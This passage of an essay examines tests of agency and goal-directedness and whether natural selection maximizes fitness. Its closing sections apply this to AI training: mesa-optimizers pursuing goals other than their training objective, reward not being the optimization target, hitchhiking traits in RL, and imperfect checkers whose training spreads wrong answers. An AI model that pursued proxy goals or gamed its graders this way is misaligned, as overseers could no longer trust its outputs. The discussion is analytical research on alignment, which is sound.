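Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that a test based only on actual behaviour could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

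Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so it tries to go right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough rounds to learn this, it will try to go left. It will also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slides the wrong way. The experimenter can find out what the mouse is after by breaking links in the chain from its choice to its position to the cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about position only as a means. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well. A variable counts as a decision if it responds to changes in its consequences and stops responding once it has none.

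A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool it. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually shape what a program does. The training process passes the test, but the finished program usually fails because nothing in it changes after training.

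By the same reasoning, a single bacterium fails the test and the evolutionary process passes. Suppose a chemist alters the drug so that the pump draws it into the cell. A bacterium with the pump keeps pumping and dies, but cells without the pump leave more descendants, so the pump disappears over many generations. The population also meets the other condition. If the pump had no effect on anything, including the cell's energy supply, changing the drug would not affect how common the pump was, except by chance. Unlike a bacterium, a single mouse that learns from experience passes the test, at least for the consequences it can learn about.

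Passing the test is weak evidence that evolution chooses anything for its expected effects. The experimenter changes the world for many rounds and observes the behaviour once it has settled, so the test does not distinguish foresight from trial and error. A person who read a warning label would pass, but so would a population that adapted because most of its members died. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds only real agents, but they assume that every agent responds optimally to each change and that only decisions adapt to their consequences. Selection violates the first assumption whenever no helpful variant exists, and the second already counts adaptation by selection as a decision, which is the question at issue.

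In the garment trade, each firm passes the test as a separate agent, because the procedure groups decisions by the outcomes they serve and each firm sets wages to serve its own profit. We can sometimes merge several agents into one, as Kenton and colleagues do with a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. But unlike rival firms, those two parts jointly pursue the same reward.

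### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents* too, and his co-authors object that its test can give different answers for what is essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. Their alternative is a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The observer picks a decision and a goal it might serve. For each level of success at the goal, the method constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. It then takes whichever of these models best predicts the real behaviour and compares it with random guessing:

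MEG = highest average of [log P(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here P is the model's probability for the action actually taken, and n is the number of possible actions. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model's average log-probability is −0.50, while a random guess gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does one that always avoids it, since this is equally unlikely to be an accident. If the choice can't affect the goal, the score is zero.

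MacDermott and colleagues avoid triviality by scoring goals about outcomes in the world. If goals could be about the actions themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the top score. They also tested the idea in a simulated grid with a cliff. An optimal route scored 37.8 when the target area was one square long, 16.8 when it was three squares long and 18.9 when it was four. Reaching the target is generally weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it when more routes succeed.

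MEG's weakness here is that it compares a goal with pure chance, not with a mechanical explanation. If we replace the mouse with a ball on a slope, and treat the direction it rolls as its decision and low ground as its goal, the ball also scores 0.69 because it always rolls downhill. The bacteria would score nearly as high if we treated the prevailing type as a decision that depends on whether the drug is present, with growth as the goal. Computing the score also requires trying out different policies in the same environment, which is hardly possible with a whole market.

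| Test | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Bacteria under an antibiotic | Competitive market | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | About 10 bits, but gravity is a plainer account | 5 bits for holding one degree out of a possible 32 | About 20 bits or 1 bit, depending on the count | Positive if costs end up unusually low | A ranking and a way of counting outcomes |
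| Internal workings | No optimizing procedure | A fixed rule | Doubtful | Found inside firms | Which parts to inspect |
| Convergence | Passes weakly | Passes with its room and heater | Passes if a resistant cell is present | Passes if costs return after a disturbance | The starting and target configurations |
| Agent or device | Device | Borderline | Device, if the growth rates are known | Depends on the observer's knowledge | The system's inputs and outputs |
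| Adaptation | Fails | Fails alone, passes with its designers | One cell fails, the evolving population passes | Each firm passes, the trade as one agent probably fails | Whether to include the process that created the system |
| MEG | High | High | High | High for some decisions, but impractical to compute | The decision and the goal variables |

Evolution passes two tests meant to detect goals or agency. The ball also scores high on one of them, MEG, and evolution passes the other only if we count the whole lineage as the system.

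### Where the system ends

The adaptation test depends most directly on where the observer draws the system's boundary, since moving the boundary turns a failure into a pass. The boundary matters for other tests too. Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs, and a ball with a robot resists many more disturbances than a ball alone. Optimization power depends less on the boundary because it is calculated only from outcomes, but the observer has just as much freedom in choosing how to count them.

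Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that goals appear only when an observer leaves out part of the system. For example, suppose a gas fills two chambers connected by a door, and a tiny demon opens the door for molecules coming from the right and closes it to those coming from the left. All the gas gathers on the left from any starting arrangement, as if its goal were to shrink. Its entropy (roughly, the number of arrangements open to it) has fallen. But the demon's memory now records where the molecules were, and the total entropy of the gas and that memory has not changed.

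*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of the paper's counterexamples to MEG are weak. In one, a stone craves cheese but can't move, so random behaviour and optimal behaviour look the same. MEG gives the stone a score of zero, which seems right.

Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger point is that the same behavior can fit both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. "Become resistant", "survive this drug" and "reproduce" all fit the bacteria equally well until someone changes the drug. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. For the mice, as for rival firms, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the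 number of possible decisions.

Newer proposals have not settled the matter. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures a system's distance from an ideal agent but admits that the definition of that ideal has weak formal grounds. Still, once an observer has chosen the system and the outcome, the answer is not arbitrary. If the system is this dish over twenty hours and the outcome is the share of resistant cells, then whether the share recovers after a disturbance is a matter of fact. The choice of system can still mislead us because of what it leaves out. Samengo remarks that species seem to improve because we do not count the corpses of those that failed as part of the species. The garment trade likewise looks better at cutting costs if we leave out the firms that went bankrupt trying.

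## Whether natural selection maximizes fitness

We can't tell what, if anything, a population is maximizing just from the fact that it reliably ends up in the same state. For natural selection, the usual answer is fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes several biology textbooks that start from this assumption, but also reports that most population geneticists doubt anyone can justify it.

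The claim that natural selection maximizes fitness must be about absolute fitness, such as the number of offspring the average member of a population leaves, because relative fitness always averages 1 across a population. People use the claim to mean either that selection raises a population's mean fitness or that it leaves each organism with the traits that are best for that organism, and one of these can be true without the other.

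### Fisher's theorem

The replicator equation describes how selection changes the mix of types in a population:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its fitness − mean fitness)

Natural selection makes types with above-average fitness more common and those with below-average fitness rarer. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many readers took it to mean that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely the types differ in fitness. On this reading, average fitness could never fall, because a variance can't be negative.

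Natural selection maximizes mean fitness if each type's fitness is fixed. Suppose one type leaves 1.0 offspring on average, another leaves 1.1, and each makes up half of the population. Mean fitness is 1.05. After one generation the better type's share is 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or about 52.4 percent, and mean fitness is about 1.0524. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that the increase over a whole generation is the variance in fitness divided by the mean (here 0.0025 / 1.05), and that Fisher's formula is exact only for continuous growth. The better type needs about 97 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent.

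Mean fitness then stays close to 1.1. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that without mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. The bacteria under an antibiotic are another such case, because neither type's growth rate depends on the mix of the two types.

Often fitness isn't fixed, because how well a type does depends on which other types are around. For this more general case, Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, writes the change as a sum:

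rate of change of mean fitness = variance in fitness + average rate of change of the types' own fitnesses

The variance measures the effect of better types becoming more common. The rest of the sum measures changes in how well each type does, and it can be negative. George Price, and later Warren Ewens, argued that Fisher had meant only the variance part. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that Fisher left out the other changes, by holding the environment constant, because he did not think selection directly caused them. Read this way, the theorem is true under very general conditions, but it no longer shows whether mean fitness goes up. Ewens concluded that it lacks the biological importance Fisher claimed for it.

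### A dilemma that selection makes worse

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Imagine animals that meet in random pairs and inherit one of the two behaviours, with the payoffs as numbers of offspring. If p is the share of cooperators, then:

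fitness of cooperators = 3p

fitness of defectors = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

mean fitness = p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p²

Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, by a margin of 1 + p, where p is the share of cooperators, so p always falls. But mean fitness is 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if nobody does, so once a few defectors appear among cooperators, selection lowers mean fitness from nearly 3 to 1. For example, if 90 percent of the animals cooperate, cooperators leave 2.7 offspring, defectors leave 4.6, and the average is 2.89. The share of cooperators in the next generation is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84 percent. After seven generations it is about 5 percent, and mean fitness is about 1.16.

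Fisher's theorem, in its modern reading, holds throughout. In Baez's sum, at 90 percent cooperators, the variance in fitness contributes about +0.32 to the rate of change of mean fitness. But as defectors spread, both types meet fewer cooperators and leave fewer offspring, which contributes about −0.53. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of about 0.21.

Selection is the only process at work here, and the environment gets worse only because defectors are spreading. It therefore doesn't help to reply that selection still tends to raise fitness and that a worsening environment hides the tendency, much as wind can hide a feather's tendency to fall. Birch also considers this defence of the theorem and rejects it.

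The population still passes Flint's test for an optimizing system, because every mixture ends up almost entirely defectors. It also has a potential function, the share of defectors, which always rises. So a population can move predictably toward one state without becoming any fitter.

### When partners share the result

If a cooperator and a defector who meet instead split their five offspring equally, each gets 2.5. Every pair produces the same total as before, so mean fitness is still 1 + 3p − p². But cooperators now leave 2.5 + 0.5p offspring, which is always more than the 1 + 1.5p that defectors leave. Starting from 90 percent, the share of cooperators rises to about 92 percent in one generation and keeps rising, and mean fitness approaches 3.

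Payoffs are symmetric if both members of any pair always get the same amount, so their interests coincide. With symmetric payoffs, the second part of Baez's sum always equals the variance. Mean fitness therefore rises at a rate of twice the variance and is itself a potential function.

*Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) presents Fisher's model of sexual reproduction in this form. The partners are the two copies of a gene that an animal inherits from its parents. They are in the same body, so they share its success or failure.

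Even so, selection may reach only a nearby maximum. Suppose that animals meet in pairs, and that each has a fitness of 2 if both are type A, 1 if both are type B, and 0 if the pair is mixed. If fewer than a third of the animals are A, they meet too few of their own kind and B takes over. Mean fitness rises to 1 and stops, although it would be 2 if every animal were A. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured populations climbing the nearest hill in a landscape and possibly getting stuck on a low one.

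The guarantee also depends on simple inheritance. Birch cites a 1964 model by the statistician Patrick Moran in which two genes affect fitness and mean fitness can fall over time, even though the fitness of each gene combination doesn't depend on how common the genes are. Mean fitness can fall because sex breaks up combinations that work well. For example, suppose organisms have one copy of each gene, and the combinations AB and ab leave 1.1 offspring while Ab and aB leave 1.0. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1.1. If they mate at random and the genes mix freely, a quarter of the next generation will be Ab or aB, and the mean will drop to 1.075.

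### Cycles and extinction

Some populations never settle. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, each animal leaves three offspring if it meets the type it beats, one if it meets the type that beats it, and two if it meets its own type. One animal's gain is the other's loss, so mean fitness is always 2, even as the mix of types changes. When rock is common, paper spreads, which helps scissors, which then helps rock. Under the replicator equation, an even mix stays the same, but any other mix of all three types cycles around it forever.

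Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) observed a cycle like this in side-blotched lizards in California. Males with orange throats take territory from males with blue throats. Blue males guard their mates against males with yellow throats, and yellow males sneak into the large territories of orange males to mate with the females there. Each kind spreads when the kind it beats is common.

No potential function can exist for a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because a quantity that always rises can't return to an earlier value when the population returns to an earlier mix. If we treated selection as an agent choosing between types, it would have to prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. Baez shows that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the mix changes, so a positive variance means that the mix is changing, but not that the population is getting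 fitter.

Birch also describes populations that settle where fitness is at a minimum. For instance, if all the birds on an island have beaks suited to the most common seeds, they compete hardest with one another, and a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak may do better. Selection can bring a population to such a minimum and then split it in two.

The prisoner's dilemma can lead to extinction. Suppose only half of all offspring survive to breed, regardless of type. This doesn't affect the competition between cooperators and defectors, but the population now needs a mean fitness of 2 to maintain its size, which requires at least 38 percent cooperators. A population of 1,000 animals, 90 percent of them cooperators, grows to almost 3,800 in five generations. By then only 31 percent cooperate, so the population begins to shrink, and by the nineteenth generation the calculated population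 is less than one animal. Defectors still do better than cooperators in every generation of the decline.

In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) tested this kind of cheating in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When these bacteria starve, they gather into mounds, where some cells turn into tough spores and many others die. Cheating strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Fiegna and Velicer put mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters became common and did little harm to the total population, while others persisted after causing a crash. In some mixtures the cheaters died out and the normal cells survived, and in others the whole population died. So cheating can drive a population to extinction, but a cheater's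 advantage over normal cells does not by itself determine whether that happens.

### The organism as a maximizer

When everyone defects, mean fitness is at its lowest, yet each animal is doing the best it can, since a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium. Birch sees this as the main attraction of making the claim about individuals instead of populations.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put that claim on a mathematical footing in a project called formal Darwinism. On one side he uses the Price equation to describe changes in gene frequencies. On the other he uses an optimization programme, a device from economics that consists of a set of possible strategies and a function that scores them. The organism plays the part of the agent, its traits are the strategy, and its expected reproduction is the score. Grafen then proves links between the two sides,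 which Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, list as follows:

1. If every organism has the best possible traits, selection changes no gene's frequency.
2. If every organism has the best possible traits, no rare new variant can spread.
3. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, selection again changes nothing.
4. If all organisms fall equally short, at least one new variant would spread if it appeared.
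5. If some organisms do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative success.
6. If selection changes nothing and no new variant could spread, every organism already has the best possible traits.

The links hold for the population with fixed fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1. The dispute is about how much they establish in other cases. Birch discusses sickle-cell anaemia, which people get if they inherit two copies of a certain gene variant. One copy protects against malaria without causing the disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with no copy leave 0.9 offspring for every 1.0 that carriers of one copy leave, and people with two copies leave 0.2. Selection stops changing the variant's frequency when about 79 percent of people have no copy, 20 percent have one and 1 percent have two. Only the 20 percent with one copy have the best traits, and they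 can't pass on their advantage reliably, because a quarter of the children of two carriers inherit no copy and another quarter inherit two. The fifth link is technically correct here, since the covariance is zero and nothing changes, but we learn little from it about whether individuals are maximizing anything.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein answers such cases by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops on the way to its final stop, a Nash equilibrium. In the sickle-cell case, a chromosome with both variants side by side could give every descendant protection against malaria, so it might spread if it arose. But the mutation may never happen, and a population may stay at a temporary stop for a very long time.

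An optimization programme like the one Gardner and Grafen use also gives each set of traits a single score, regardless of the rest of the population. In rock-paper-scissors no type has such a score, so it is unclear what an animal would be maximizing. Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's links establish a biologically meaningful general principle of maximization. He recommends looking for principles that apply under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. In *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, Okasha and Paternotte share Grafen's aim of making the idea of design precise, though they also raise problems. Wilson reports that Okasha, in his 2018 book, found no theoretical justification for the claim that selection maximizes fitness in general, and treated how well adapted organisms are as an empirical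 question.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replies that Okasha has missed the point of Fisher's theorem. Gardner thinks the theorem is important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal, not because it predicts perfect organisms. Biologists can then work out what would be best for such an agent and test the resulting predictions. According to Veit, Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

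Baez's proof supports Okasha on this point because it uses no facts about organisms. The same equations fit almost any set of positive quantities that change over time. For example, in a lump of ore containing two radioactive elements, we can define an element's "fitness" as its decay rate with a minus sign. The slower-decaying element then makes up more and more of what is left, and mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, but nobody would call the atoms agents. Gardner is more convincing about the usefulness of thinking in terms of agents. People are good at solving problems about agents with goals, and this approach has helped biologists find testable predictions, though they still need to find out where it works.

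### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that an organism can be treated as an agent with a goal if it has unity of purpose, meaning that all its traits serve one end. He compares this to requiring that a person's goals be consistent and that their actions further those goals. We can make sense of someone who falls a little short, but if the conflicts are too many or too serious, we can no longer say what the person is trying to do.

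In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. They therefore have far fewer working sperm, but all of them carry the X. As in the dilemma, a variant gains a larger share of a smaller total. These males father only daughters, so if every male carried the chromosome, the population would run out of males and die out. Another of Okasha's examples is an ant infected with a liver fluke, a parasitic worm that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke reproduce, so biologists can't explain it by looking for a benefit to the ant.

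Such conflicts are usually minor, because organisms have ways of suppressing them. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an even chance of getting into any one of them. A gene can't gain at the expense of the other copy, so it does better mainly by helping the whole body reproduce. Okasha therefore thinks there is a stronger case for describing organisms as agents than for describing selection itself as one. Nothing similar makes the results of selection in different populations serve the same end.

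Predators and prey, such as Yudkowsky's foxes and rabbits, are the clearest example of selection improving a trait without making a species more successful. Suppose foxes chasing rabbits succeed in half their chases. Faster foxes eat better and leave more young, so foxes get faster and rabbits die more often. Faster rabbits are then more likely to survive, so rabbits get faster until foxes again catch only half. Both species now spend more energy on running, but neither is more successful than before, because each species' improvement cancelled the other's.

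### Groups

A group within one species is a harder case, because its members may gain from each other's success. In *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Okasha explains that this is often not enough to sustain altruism. A group of altruists will probably do better than a group of selfish individuals, but within any mixed group the selfish ones do better. Early models assumed that individuals are replaced much faster than groups, in which case selfishness takes over inside the groups before competition between groups has much effect.

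Gardner and Grafen asked when a group counts as a maximizing agent. They used the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them, and checked which of Grafen's six links held. All six hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. Only four hold if the members differ but all have the same expected reproduction. If members differ and can compete with each other, none holds in general.

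We can see why by treating each pair in the prisoner's dilemma as a group of two. Each case in the table starts with 90 percent cooperators.

| Pairs | Payoffs when a cooperator meets a defector | Cooperators after one generation | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, each keeps its own payoff | 0 and 5 | 84 percent | Falls |
| Random, partners split the total | 2.5 each | 92 percent | Rises |
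| Identical partners only | They never meet | 96 percent | Rises |

Having identical partners can let a better type spread when splitting the total doesn't, as the game with types A and B shows. If everyone is B, a single A will be paired with a B and get nothing, so A can't spread even though two A's would do twice as well as two B's. If partners are instead always identical, an A is paired with another A and spreads. The fourth and sixth links fail because the variants that would produce a better kind of group aren't guaranteed to end up together.

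*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the result to insect colonies with one queen and sterile workers. The workers can't compete to reproduce, so all selection is between colonies. The six links hold whether the colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. But if the workers are unrelated to the queen, genes that make them better workers may never reach the next generation, and selection can't improve what they do.

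If workers can lay eggs, or the colony has a second queen, selection within the colony returns and all six links fail. This rules out most real colonies, since biologists have found a single queen completely controlling reproduction only in some stingless bees and ants. Red fire ants are a counterexample, because workers with one variant of a gene behead queens that lack it, as Wilson describes. This helps the variant spread whether or not it helps the colony.

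Treating a colony as an agent can be a good approximation even where the exact proof fails. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, but other workers eat most of them, and Gardner and Grafen think this suppresses competition well enough for biologists to understand most of a colony's traits as serving the colony. They add that the egg-eating itself can't be explained this way. A colony is like an agent only once something has suppressed the competition inside it, so an explanation of the egg-eating has to start with how policing the others benefits each worker's genes.

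If a variant can spread only by adding to a total that its competitors or partners share, selection tends to raise that total, within the limits of inheritance and the variants that arise. Fixed fitnesses, equal splits and identical partners each meet this condition. If a variant can also gain by taking from others, the total may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the payoffs.

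## Whether what is selected for is a goal

Even when selection reliably raises some quantity, other quantities usually rise with it, and we need a way to say which matters. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), illustrates the problem with a child's toy. Balls of several sizes start at the top of a tube, above sieves with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green, so all the balls that reach the bottom are green.

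Sober distinguishes selection for a property, which happens because of that property, from selection of things, which covers whatever gets through, including properties that made no difference. In his example, a sieve lets only small balls through and all the small balls are green, so there is selection of green balls but selection for smallness. Price's equation doesn't capture this distinction. If half of the balls are small and green and the rest are neither, the covariance with relative success is 0.5 whether we score the balls for size or for colour. So anyone who says that evolution has a target must explain why the target is one of the properties that rose together and not another.

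### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when two traits always occur together, nobody can explain what makes one of them, rather than the other, the trait that was selected for. He made the argument in *Against Darwinism* (2008) and again in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), a book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. One of his examples is whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. In bears that never leave the snow, the two traits always occur together, so the record of births and deaths is the same under both descriptions. The descriptions differ only about cases that never arose, such as a white bear on dark ground.

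A breeder can think about cases that never arose and decide which of the two properties to breed for. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor held that only actual events can affect it. He considered whether a law of nature connecting one of the properties with survival could settle the matter instead, but he doubted that such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on the animal and its circumstances. He concluded that without a mind or a law, nothing makes it true that one property was selected for and not the other.

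Fodor's argument would rule out a target for evolution, but it would rule out much else too. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If Fodor is right, biologists can't say that animals have hearts because of the pumping rather than the noise.

### Causes and descriptions

Sober replied in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that selection for a property is a matter of what causes what. If someone painted a small ball red, it would still fall through the toy, and a large ball painted green would still get stuck. These statements are true because of the size of the holes, even though the toy has no mind. Smallness also doesn't have to help everywhere, as long as it made the difference here.

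Biologists can sometimes change one trait and leave the others alone, which is the equivalent of repainting the balls. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes an experiment that Malte Andersson published in 1982 on the long-tailed widowbird, an African bird whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. Long tails might have accompanied success only because healthier males grow them. Andersson's team trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more success in mating, but the males with shortened tails held their territories just as long. So tail length itself attracts females, and it doesn't seem to matter for keeping a territory. This is evidence against the paper's use of the bird as an example of a trait that merely accompanies success.

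The polar bear is a slightly different case because one of its two properties causes the other. White fur makes a bear match the snow, which makes it hard to see. White fur wouldn't hide the bear on dark ground, so whiteness helps only by making the bear match its surroundings. Sober's method handles this case too, but it allows several true descriptions, each naming a different step in the causal sequence. We can say that there was selection for white fur, for camouflage or for catching more seals.

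Dennett's response to this kind of problem is that interpretation is unavoidable. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he imagines zookeepers who rescue some fly-catching frogs and feed them by launching pellets past them. At first the frogs' eyes seem to be fly detectors that respond to pellets by mistake. After many generations in which frogs survive by catching pellets, it is more natural to call the eyes pellet detectors. Dennett thinks there is no exact moment when the function changes and no hidden fact that settles the borderline cases. He says the same about the contents of human thoughts, so he doesn't regard this as a special weakness of Darwinism.

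Sober has the better answer to Fodor, since causes do distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping, though Dennett is right that causes don't always pick out a single best description. Neither reply shows that evolution has a target. Sober's argument establishes only which property made a difference in the past. His toy selects for smallness, but it will never look for another way to collect small balls if someone blocks the holes. On Dennett's account, any target is part of our interpretation, which changes when the zookeepers change the frogs' food.

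### Whether humans defied evolution

In AI safety, people often say that evolution had a goal and that humans defied it. The standard version comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is about training processes that search for a program that scores well on some objective. If that program also searches for ways to achieve something, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and calls the training process the base optimizer. Each has its own objective, and the two objectives may not match.

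Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as their example of a base optimizer. They took its objective to be inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of relatives. They noted that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out responses that selection has built into them. Humans, however, can plan, and so can do things that never came up in their evolutionary past. But people rarely care how common their genes are, and when they use their abilities for their own ends, for example by deciding not to have children, they may do badly by evolution's objective. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a capable AI might similarly do well in training and then use its abilities for something else.

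Kaj Sotala objected to the premise in his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. Among the bacteria under an antibiotic, there is selection for the pump, and we can predict how fast it will spread from the fitness of the resistant cells. "Selection for fitness" doesn't refer to any further property of the cells. In humans, the traits selected for included a taste for sweet food, sexual desire and attachment to children. People still have all of these traits and act on them. On Sotala's view, then, humans mostly still do what was selected for, and there was no target for them to abandon.

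Sotala is right about the word "target". Sober's distinction supports the argument, because a trait can cause an animal to leave more offspring, but the animal's high expected number of offspring is the result to be explained. The objection is less damaging to the lesson that Hubinger and colleagues drew, because they can restate it without giving evolution a goal. Traits spread because of their effect on reproduction, yet people seldom want reproduction as such. If a training process keeps whatever scores well, the system it produces may likewise want things that accompanied a high score.

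Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the analogy in roughly this form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the connection between what a process trains for and what its products end up wanting is indirect and hard to predict. For example, people inherited a taste for sugar but now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that early humans had to find enough calories would hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's wants to be at least as strange, and think this would be fatal.

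Critics have attacked both steps. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), pointed out that evolution adjusted genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, whereas AI training adjusts the finished network directly. AI training therefore lacks one cause of the mismatch in humans, though a network can still learn a stand-in for what its trainers wanted. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), questioned the step from strange wants to disaster, arguing that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

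Evolution selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced creatures that don't pursue that as a goal, so selection by a criterion doesn't guarantee that the products will adopt it. The analogy supports only this modest conclusion, because human evolution is a single case and human ancestors had no concept of a gene. They could not have adopted the criterion as a goal even if doing so would have helped. A language model has read a great deal about how people train and grade AI systems, so it may have the concepts it would need to adopt its training criterion as a goal.

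### What reward does

Alexander Turner, then an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that a program trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward, even though people tend to imagine that it does. In the methods Turner had in mind, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the program, which may never observe it. When an action gets a high reward, the algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it.

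In Turner's example, a robot gets reward for putting away trash, and training might produce a rule like "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes this example from an essay that calls such a rule a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. The rule earns reward without referring to it, so it gains influence the way a taste for sugar spread among animals with no concept of calories. Turner argued only that we shouldn't expect a program to want reward by default, not that it never could.

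The comparison with natural selection is mathematically sound. Soubki and colleagues derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning by treating a model's possible answers as a population. An answer's "fitness" is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before:

change in average trait = covariance(new probability / old probability, trait) + average change in the answers' own trait scores

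The last term weights each answer by its new probability. If the trait depends only on the text, as politeness does, this term is zero. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a replicator-style equation by a similar route, for training in which an automatic checker sometimes makes mistakes. In its analysis, the outcome depends on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, the difference is positive and wrong answers die out. If it accepts 40 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones, the difference is negative and wrong answers take over. Training spreads the kind of answer the checker accepts more often, even if everyone involved wanted correct answers.

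Soubki and colleagues also built an artificial case of selection of a trait without selection for it. They gave a simple program 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality score determined how likely each response was to earn reward. They also marked some responses with a trait that had no effect on reward. Training made the trait spread when it was more common among the good responses and decline when it was less common among them, just as the toy delivers green balls.

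Their experiment with a real language model is harder to classify. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but each question came with a hint that supposedly came from another person. In separate runs, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints, checking whether changing the hint changed the answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models whose hints had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or on models trained without hints. Adding up the covariances from step to step predicted the change in hint-following to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

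Soubki and colleagues call hint-following a hitchhiker because it isn't part of the reward. But with four options, a guess is right 25 percent of the time, so copying the hint beats guessing exactly when hints are right more often than that. In the runs where copying took over, it helped to earn reward, so by Sober's standard there was selection for it. A designer can therefore create selection for a trait without including it in the reward.

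### Products that pursue the criterion

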